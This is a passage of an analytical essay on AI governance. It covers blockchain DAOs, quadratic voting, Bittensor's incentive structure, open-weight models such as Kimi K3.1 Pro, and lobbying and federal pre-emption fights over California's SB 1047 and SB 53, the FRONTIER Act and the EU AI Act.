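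One of that paper's examples supports a different conclusion, that employees can influence a conventional company without a blockchain. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees petitioned against military uses of their technology, and managers gave up a contract. The employees had influence because the company needed them.

DAO Governance Framework's *AI Governance DAO* sets out the most ambitious plan, the aiGovDAO. Members would earn voting power through useful work instead of buying it. They would first publish free AI tools, and later charge customers for specialised versions and share the fees. The DAO would pay the best wages and lead the market, on the assumption that the best way to guide a technology is to be its main developer. Nobody appears to have built it. The DAO would have to outspend the largest technology companies before it constrained them, and its members would then be running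 a frontier developer themselves.

Inclusive.AI is a more modest system that has been built. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) tested it with 114 Americans, who read GPT-4's summary of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed the summary with an AI system and with one another. They then had 48 hours to vote, using blockchain accounts and voting tokens, on four ways to change how models interpret such videos. The most popular option was to provide more specific facts.

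The software worked, and most participants were satisfied with the process. But the vote was not binding, and some participants doubted that developers would act on it. Sharma and colleagues suggest government guidelines and later audits to make sure they do. If enforcing a vote takes a government and an auditor, the blockchain adds fairly little.

### What a smart contract cannot see

A smart contract can read only what is on its blockchain. It can check that it holds $50 million, but not what data a developer trained a model on, whether anyone ran the safety tests, or how a customer used the model. Somebody has to report these facts, and the members have to trust the report.

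An oracle is a system that brings outside facts onto a blockchain. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, most oracles relay clean, structured data, such as prices. Messier questions usually need human judgement. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, uses an oracle called UMA. Someone proposes an answer, others have a limited time to dispute it, and UMA token holders vote if the dispute continues. The answers people give to UMA are 98.2% accurate overall. GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions correctly.

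These are good results, but most of those questions have answers that anyone can look up. Whether a developer took adequate precautions against misuse is a matter of judgement, and much of the evidence is on the developer's own computers. The last step is also still a token vote. In March 2025 Polymarket paid out as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although it hadn't yet. One large token holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

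Cryptography can help verify narrower facts. *TAO* (2025) describes a system in which someone who reports a neural network's output puts down a deposit. Anyone who thinks the output is false can challenge it by putting down a deposit too, and the loser forfeits their deposit. Random audits catch some errors that nobody challenges. Other systems run the model in a sealed part of a chip that certifies which program ran, or produce a mathematical proof that the computation was correct without revealing the weights.

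An auditor could use such tools to expose a developer that showed the auditor one model and sold customers another. The tools couldn't show that the certified model was safe, or that the developer wasn't training a second one elsewhere.

Deposits might work better as a penalty that the developer pays in advance. If breaking a promise would earn a developer $100 million and an auditor would catch the violation 20% of the time, a deposit above $500 million would make it unprofitable, because the developer would expect to lose more than $100 million. The money would already be set aside, so the developer couldn't claim to be unable to pay or drag out a lawsuit. But the auditor would decide whether the developer lost the deposit, and an ordinary bank could hold it as well as a blockchain could.

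### Token voting and quadratic voting

Most DAOs use token voting, in which each token is worth one vote. This favours the rich and ignores how strongly people feel. Someone with a slight preference gets as many votes as someone with the same number of tokens whose livelihood is at stake.

Quadratic voting is meant to correct both faults. Members receive or buy credits, and n votes on a proposal cost n² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second another 3 and the third another 5. Because each extra vote costs more, people tend to stop once the next one costs more than it is worth to them. In theory, someone who cares three times as much as a neighbour therefore buys about three times as many votes.

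| Who spends the 10,000 credits | Token voting | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10,000 votes | 100 votes |
| 100 people with 100 credits each | 10,000 votes | 1,000 votes |
| One holder with 100 false identities | 10,000 votes | 1,000 votes |
| One holder with 10,000 false identities | 10,000 votes | 10,000 votes |

The first two rows show the appeal of quadratic voting, since a hundred ordinary members can outvote one rich member by ten to one. The last two show its weakness, which is that a holder can gain votes by opening false accounts. Dividing C credits equally among k accounts gives √(kC) votes in total, and with enough accounts the result is the same as under token voting. Anyone can create thousands of blockchain accounts at almost no cost.

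Token voting doesn't have this problem, because splitting a pile of tokens doesn't make it larger. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that blockchains weight power by coins or computing power partly because they have no official identities to rely on. Quadratic voting needs proof that each account belongs to a different person. Organisers could check passports, but many people don't have one, and some would be afraid to link their name to a political vote. The company behind the World network scans people's irises instead, and regulators in countries including Kenya and Spain have ordered it to stop on privacy grounds. In every case, somebody has to decide who counts as a person.

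Proof of identity wouldn't stop bribery either. A holder who paid a hundred real people $20 each to follow instructions would get the same 1,000 votes for an extra $2,000. Secret ballots make bribery harder because the buyer can't check how people voted, but blockchain votes are usually public.

Inclusive.AI avoided the identity problem by recruiting participants through a survey platform. Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned them to quadratic or weighted voting, and gave either equal tokens to everyone or 80% of the tokens to a fifth of the group. They conclude that the voting method significantly influenced the outcome. Each option's share of the tokens varied between groups, but the four options finished in the same order in all four groups. The rules probably matter more when a few rich members want something that most others oppose, which this experiment didn't test.

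### Who votes and who wins

DAOs have a poor democratic record. Balietti and colleagues review studies covering hundreds of them. In one study, turnout fell over time to between 1% and 2% of eligible voters. In another, average participation was 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations. That gap is large, though the corporate figure slightly overstates how widely shareholders participate, because large investment funds cast many of the votes.

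Power is also concentrated among those who do vote. In a study of 342 DAOs, voters who each held more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power. In 7.5% of the 872 DAOs in another study, the project's own contributors had enough votes on average to decide matters alone. Insiders who managed proposals also earned 9.5% more than the market by trading tokens around votes.

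Low turnout makes a DAO cheap to capture. If its tokens are worth $1 billion and holders of 5% of them usually vote, somebody could buy slightly more than 5% for about $50 million, outvote the usual voters, and sell the tokens afterwards. In July 2024 a large holder known as Humpy narrowly passed a proposal to move about $24 million in tokens from Compound, a lending service, into a vault Humpy controlled. After an outcry, Humpy agreed to drop the proposal in exchange for a new scheme to reward token holders.

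A DAO that could delay a frontier model would be a far more attractive target. The developer, its competitors and several governments could each easily afford to spend $50 million. Earned votes, like those in the aiGovDAO plan, would be harder to buy, but they would give most of the power to people who build AI, who have interests of their own.

### The DAO and Beanstalk

In spring 2016 the first famous DAO, called The DAO, raised about $150 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Its members were to vote on how to invest the money.

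Its code had a flaw. When a member withdrew money, the smart contract sent the payment before it reduced the member's recorded balance. In June an attacker wrote a program that responded to each payment by requesting another. The smart contract still showed the old balance, so it kept paying. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether locked up for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to respond. They wrote a new version of Ethereum that overrode the DAO's code by moving the ether to a place where investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted this version in July, and the investors got their money back. A minority of the network refused to switch, arguing that nobody should rewrite a blockchain's history, and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

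In 2022, Beanstalk, which ran a digital currency, lost about $182 million through a vote that followed its rules. Its DAO let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal one day after its submission. The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the DAO's funds, waited a day and borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency through a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. Depositing the money in Beanstalk gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes. Within that transaction, which took seconds, the attacker passed the proposal, transferred the funds and repaid the loan.

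Beanstalk could have prevented the theft by counting only the tokens that members held when the proposal was made, as in step 2 above. Well-designed DAOs now do this and also have longer waiting periods. But a waiting period is a disadvantage if the DAO has to stop a dangerous model quickly. The DAO could give a few people emergency powers instead, but members would then have to trust them, which is what the DAO was supposed to avoid.

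### When members are liable

American courts have mostly held that the law can reach a DAO, though people once hoped that having no office or directors would protect it. In 2023 a federal judge in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, which ran an illegal trading platform, and ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The regulator had argued that the founders moved their business to a DAO to make it "enforcement-proof". It delivered the lawsuit partly through the DAO's online help chat.

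Members may also be personally liable. Victims of a $55 million theft from bZx, Ooki's predecessor, argued that its DAO was a general partnership, a business in which each partner is liable for all the debts. In 2023 another California judge found this plausible enough to let the claim against some token holders proceed. In 2024 a third reached a similar conclusion about Lido DAO and three of its large investors. These early rulings decided only whether the cases could continue.

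If courts applied the same reasoning to a DAO that controlled an AI model, someone with $50 of tokens who voted to release the model could in theory owe millions. The regulator in the Ooki case counted people as members if they had voted with their tokens, so a cautious holder would have one more reason not to vote. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021, and it added a non-profit form in 2024. This protects members, but a victim can then recover only what the DAO owns. A state that grants this protection to a DAO controlling dangerous technology should require insurance in return.

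### How Bittensor rewards AI work

Bittensor is a working network that pays strangers to produce AI. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the network had 128 active subnets, each a marketplace for one kind of work, such as generating images or predicting how proteins fold. Its currency, TAO, was worth about $3.4 billion in total.

Participants called miners do the work, and others called validators score it. For every 100 TAO that a subnet distributes, 41 go to miners, 41 to validators and 18 to the subnet's owner. Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, the TAO that they or their backers have committed.

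Suppose one validator has 60% of a subnet's stake and another has 40%. The first gives a miner a score of 0.2 and the second gives 0.8. Bittensor finds the highest score that at least half the stake supports, here 0.2, and lowers the second validator's score to match. This stops a dishonest minority from inflating a friend's pay. But validators also earn more when they agree with the majority of the stake, so the second validator has a reason to copy the first even if the miner's work was excellent.

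In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) studied 121,567 accounts on all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts could have formed a majority by combining their stake. Rewards followed stake much more closely than performance. For miners, the correlation with reward was 0.5 to 0.8 for stake and 0.1 to 0.3 for performance.

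Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and their data ends just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. One account can also hold many people's stake, or one person can have many accounts. Their measure may overstate the network's performance because it mostly reflects whether validators agree with each other. A subnet could score well even if the other validators all copied a mistaken one.

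Bittensor has no model specification. Opentensor Foundation's *The Bittensor Delegates Charter*, a voluntary statement of principles, explains that the network "cannot have a charter" because it only combines its participants' preferences. In practice, subnet owners and the validators with the most stake do much of what a developer's managers do, with less public scrutiny. Each owner decides what counts as good work on their subnet, and these validators decide who has done it.

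### Who controls Bittensor

Bittensor's top-level governance is much more centralised. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, members can't vote on the blockchain. Changes to the network's software go through the Triumvirate, a group that holds three digital keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation.

Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes a Senate of leading validators, more than half of whom had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. The developers have since removed the Senate from the software. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) proposes a new system, which was still not in use in August 2026. Two of the Triumvirate's three members would have to approve a proposal. Up to 32 large stakeholders and subnet owners would then have at most two days to stop it, and it would take effect unless 51% voted against it. If all 32 seats were filled, 17 people would apparently have to notice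 a bad proposal, understand it and vote against it in that time.

This arrangement led to a public quarrel in April 2026. Covenant AI had used Bittensor to train Covenant-72B, which it calls the largest language model ever pretrained in a decentralised way. Its founder, Sam Dare, announced that Covenant was leaving Bittensor. He accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, among other things, of controlling the Triumvirate and suspending Covenant's rewards to punish it. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare used that phrase to describe the network's governance. TAO's price fell 15% within two hours.

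Steeves replied that he couldn't suspend rewards and had only sold some tokens, as any holder may. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that he didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate. Outsiders can't settle who was right about the punishment. But nobody disputes that three keys control the software, so the network is decentralised only as long as the keyholders want it to be.

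Steeves responded to Covenant's departure that same evening by announcing that subnet owners would have to lock up tokens to show their commitment. A version of the change went live after weeks of debate, according to TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping*. The change is meant to warn investors before an owner leaves, but it doesn't give members any more control over the three keys.

### Leaving with a copy

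Covenant could leave with its knowledge and staff, and users of open software can sometimes leave with a copy of the whole network. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a social network on a blockchain, and with it a large stake in the network's tokens. Several cryptocurrency exchanges then used their customers' tokens to vote in operators Sun favoured. Many users responded by copying the network, including its posts and accounts but not Sun's tokens. Much of the community moved to the copy, called Hive.

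Open weights give an AI developer's customers a similar choice. A business that runs a downloaded model can keep using it if the developer raises prices, adds restrictions or goes bankrupt. The business can also change the model's values, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1. This limits the developer's power without requiring a vote.

The threat to leave works only if the copy is good enough. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed models are still some months ahead, but many businesses don't need the best. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report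 on American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, that have adopted Chinese open models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

A copy also stays as it was when somebody made it. Hive's users could keep writing new posts, but Moonshot's customers can't produce the next Kimi without a great deal of computing power. They depend on Moonshot or a similar company to keep publishing weights, and any such company can stop when this no longer suits its business. In an August 2026 essay on Techdirt's *decentralization* page, Mike Masnick agrees with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the dangers of concentrated AI but calls him the last person to trust to deliver an open alternative.

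### The price of having no off switch

The ability to leave weakens good restrictions as well as bad ones. A government agency that wanted AI for mass surveillance, a use Anthropic refused to allow, could run a downloaded model on its own computers without any developer's permission, and only a law could stop it.

No one can recall Kimi K3.1 Pro either. Anthropic could disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 because it ran them on servers it controlled. After 4 November, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could have disabled every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The congressional report warned that even removing Chinese models from American companies later would take years. It recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models to compete.

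As a precaution, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the release. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Filtering is still better than training a model to refuse, because a user can more easily remove a refusal than teach a missing skill. But anyone with the weights and a collection of hacking manuals can try to restore the skill.

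Finding someone to hold responsible is also harder. Suppose a stranger downloads a model, removes its safeguards and publishes the result, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. The original developer will blame the stranger, who may be anonymous, and the criminal probably can't pay. Ordinary product liability was designed for a manufacturer that a court can find. A DAO that published the weights would be even harder to sue if its members lived around the world and used false names.

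The drawbacks of open weights are acceptable when the dispute is about a model's politics, taste or excessive caution. A model that expresses unwelcome opinions does limited harm, and the freedom to replace it protects people from the developer, the government and a majority of voters. If a model could help somebody make a pathogen, the harm from one carelessly handled copy might outweigh the benefits of a thousand good ones. Governments should therefore treat open weights differently depending on what the model can do, instead of favouring or opposing them in general.

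A reasonable compromise would be to require developers of the most capable models to offer them only through their own servers for six months before publishing the weights. Moonshot published its weights 12 days after releasing the model. A longer delay would give regulators and customers time to discover dangerous abilities while the model could still be withdrawn. Users who wanted to leave a developer could still switch to a slightly older model, and competition from that model would still limit what any one developer could impose on them.

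## Lobbying, pre-emption and relocation

Developers of open models would probably oppose a compulsory six-month wait before publishing weights, and could start fighting it long before it became law. A company can persuade legislators to soften a bill, or supply the information and staff that legislators rely on to write it. It can fund candidates who oppose the bill, ask a higher level of government for a weaker law that overrides it, or press for a later start date, and if these fail, it can threaten to move.

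### How companies influence AI policy

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term only when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest. Their definition excludes bad laws that industry did not influence and good laws that companies asked for.

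In January and February 2024 the researchers conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They invited nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts named each channel of influence as important.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
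| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Giving researchers money, jobs or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding awkward facts and publicising good ones | 9 |
| Status | Impressing officials with technical expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsoring content and events, or befriending journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Funding campaigns, or offering favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

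AI developers can set the agenda for regulation before a bill exists. Several had already published safety frameworks when California's legislators made such frameworks the centre of SB 53. That may have been a sensible choice, but it meant the debate began with the companies' own idea of regulation.

Staff also move between government and industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have benefited the company.

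In economists' classic theory of capture, large companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three of the experts raised a similar concern, and most worried more about weak or absent regulation. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy. The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much companies achieved through it. They also predate the 2026 elections, so donations would probably rank higher now.

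### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its stricter predecessor, SB 1047. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists many of the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 left out.

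| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety plan, security measures and the ability to shut the model down | No equivalent duties |
| Release | Banned if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the company publishes a report |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
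| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Liability for harm | Attorney General could also seek damages | Fines only |

For a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, the maximum fine under SB 1047 would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed new regulator and most penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm. He made many of the changes it wanted, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lobbying had therefore weakened SB 1047 before the veto.

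SB 53 also became weaker. Legislators dropped a plan for audits from 2030 and a provision in early drafts that let the Attorney General update the law's definitions. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. It is harder to establish which company asked for which cut, and academics as well as companies argued that the shutdown requirement would hurt open-source development. The case for removing audits was weaker, since the expert group Newsom appointed after his veto had favoured outside assessments.

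Defenders of SB 53 can reply that SB 1047 never constrained anybody because the governor vetoed it. He signed the narrower SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, approves of SB 53's light-touch approach but points out that xAI can comply by publishing a minimal framework.

New York has since adopted the 72-hour deadline that California dropped, and Illinois has adopted the yearly audits. California may go further with AB 1. A weak first law is much easier to accept if legislators can strengthen it later, so federal pre-emption could matter more than any single cut to SB 53.

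### Federal attempts to override the states

Pre-emption means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a statute, but a president can't do it by executive order.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Bullock writes that the ban would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

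President Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that existing federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state laws.

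These threats may have worked in Colorado before any court ruled. In 2024 the state passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. Colorado had already postponed the original law and Polis had long doubted it, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

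A more serious proposal came from Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan. Their draft Great American AI Act, published in June 2026, combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, because federal agencies have far more capacity than Illinois to write detailed rules for auditors. But he thought its pre-emption was broad enough to make the bill harmful overall. He would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents if they replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

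The two sponsors' next bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, came close to this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in those three areas, while keeping general laws and laws that protect children. In return, large developers would face annual audits and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

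This would be a good trade for the public today, but possibly a bad one later. The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which most Claude models of 2026 seem to fall below, and lets a federal official raise it but apparently not lower it. If the threshold proved too high, states couldn't regulate the models it missed. The bill would probably also block AB 1's evaluators, though perhaps not SB 27's limits on research.

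In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would stay in force. This is a better design, though somebody would have to decide which law protects people more if, for example, a state required reports on many more incidents but allowed companies more time to send them.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. Trump could veto a bill that he thought left the states too much power.

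### Matching state laws

OpenAI has also supported reaching a national standard by having states pass matching laws. In August 2025 it urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. When New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53, OpenAI welcomed the similarity but still preferred a federal law.

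If a few large states have nearly identical rules, a developer will probably follow them everywhere, and Congress can copy them later. Some copying has already happened, since Bullock found that the June draft took some of its wording almost directly from SB 53. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, told Tech Brew that state lawmakers already work together to keep their laws fairly uniform (*Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, 2025).

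Matching state laws save companies money on lawyers without making anyone less safe, provided that the states match the stricter version. New York matched the weaker version when it gave up its ban on unreasonably risky models. But states can still depart from the shared rules, as Illinois partly did by adding audits, so matching laws are much less dangerous than a federal ban on stronger laws.

### Election spending

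AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on the condition that it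 didn't spend the money on elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, about 42% of what both networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may have gained very little.

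The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most that Leading the Future spent on one of these races was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

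The results suggest that money can't easily make an unpopular industry popular. It could still discourage legislators from sponsoring a bill, because few want to be the next to have $8 million spent against them. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress came largely from this fear, and that the industry's losses have reduced that influence. AI companies may lose influence in the same way.

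Public First's spending gave New York voters a more balanced argument, but it also made the campaign for regulation depend on people connected to a frontier developer. If Anthropic and the public want different rules, as they may over Anthropic's leaked federal bill, the public has no comparable source of money.

### Europe's postponed rules

Companies can gain a lot from delaying a law, even if its content stays the same. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants or helps operate medical devices, to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules, and the EU agreed new dates in 2026.

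| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. Some member states had also failed to appoint regulators, and the Commission wanted to reduce costs for European businesses. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

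Without the standards, small companies couldn't easily comply, because nobody had explained what the rule required. However, industry representatives do much of the work on such standards, so companies could benefit from delays they helped to cause. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected some companies of deliberately slowing standards bodies. That is not evidence that companies did so here, but legislators could remove the incentive to delay by publishing simple default rules that apply if the standards are late.

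The postponement did not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore still had to answer the AI Office's questions about safety incidents, although many of their business customers gained more time.

### Whether developers would leave

During the debate on SB 1047, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever the developer was headquartered.

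His reply shows why the wording of a law matters. Suppose a company earns $3 billion a year from customers in California, and a safety law costs it $50 million a year. If the law covers every model sold in the state, moving the headquarters to Texas saves nothing, because the company can avoid the law only by giving up those sales. If it covers only models trained in the state, the company can avoid it by training on rented computers in Texas, while keeping its customers and its office in California. OpenAI already uses a very large data centre in Abilene, Texas.

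American courts have allowed some state laws that apply to any product sold in the state, wherever it was made. California bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, is the best-known international precedent. Since 2018 it has applied to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Microsoft extended its main privacy rights to customers worldwide, and Brazil passed a similar law within months. But Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which kept them from claiming the law's protection. The law still covered users in Europe, but whether people elsewhere gained similar protections depended on what suited each company and on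 what other governments did.

AI safety rules would probably spread in a similarly uneven way. Once a company has tested a model and published the results for European regulators, Americans can read them too. But a company can easily restrict a feature only in Europe, or not offer the product there at all. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. A company's threat to withdraw a particular product is therefore believable, even if few would believe a threat to leave the whole market.

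The serious gap in a law that depends on sales is internal use, because a developer could keep its most capable model for its own research and never sell it. A state can still regulate a company with offices and staff there, which is one reason OpenAI's promise to Bonta to stay in California is valuable.

### What rivalry with China changes

Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future has argued that a patchwork of state laws will "slow us in the race against China", according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. Nathan Leamer, who runs the group's advocacy arm, would override state laws without adding federal consumer protections specific to AI, and let courts deal with harm afterwards. That might work for an inaccurate chatbot, but if a catastrophe costs more than the developer owns, a court can't make the developer pay for all of it.

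Competition with China is a weak argument against disclosure laws. Writing a safety framework and reporting accidents takes some staff time but hardly slows research. Chinese companies that sell models in California have to obey the same laws, and in China they must pass the government's political tests before launch. Competition is also a reason for some safety rules, because a developer with poor security could lose its model weights to Chinese spies.

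Competition from China is a much better argument against strict limits on development. The best open Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones. If SB 27 delayed American research by a year, a delay its supporters consider optimistic, Chinese developers might overtake the companies it covers. Whether that would be worse than continuing at full speed depends on how dangerous the next models are, but legislators who want a long delay should try to get China to accept one too.

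### Using industry's expertise

Legislators can't avoid these problems by refusing to listen to companies. Without Kaplan's figures, few outsiders could have discovered how many Claude models SB 53 seems to miss. Those figures came from a company with an interest in the rules, but they strengthened the case for extending the rules.

Wei and colleagues accept that some industry influence is inevitable and desirable. Their main remedy is to give governments, universities and civil society groups enough money and technical staff to check what companies tell them. They also recommend independent research funding, stricter ethics rules for officials who leave for industry, and more disclosure of lobbying. But strict rules on changing jobs could keep the best engineers out of government, and most of the experts doubted disclosure would be enough. Many thought little could be done about officials'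 admiration for successful technology executives.

One interviewee said that the stage before anyone drafts a law may be the most important, because it largely determines what the law will look like. Legislators should therefore consult independent researchers and consumer groups before they write a bill, rather than only asking for comments on a text that companies have already influenced.

They could also publish every amendment that a company requests and the company's reasons for it. Voters could then find out who wanted California's reporting deadline to be 15 days instead of 72 hours. The change might well be reasonable if engineers had explained that they needed the time to investigate, but legislators would have found it harder to agree if the only explanation was that companies disliked the shorter deadline.
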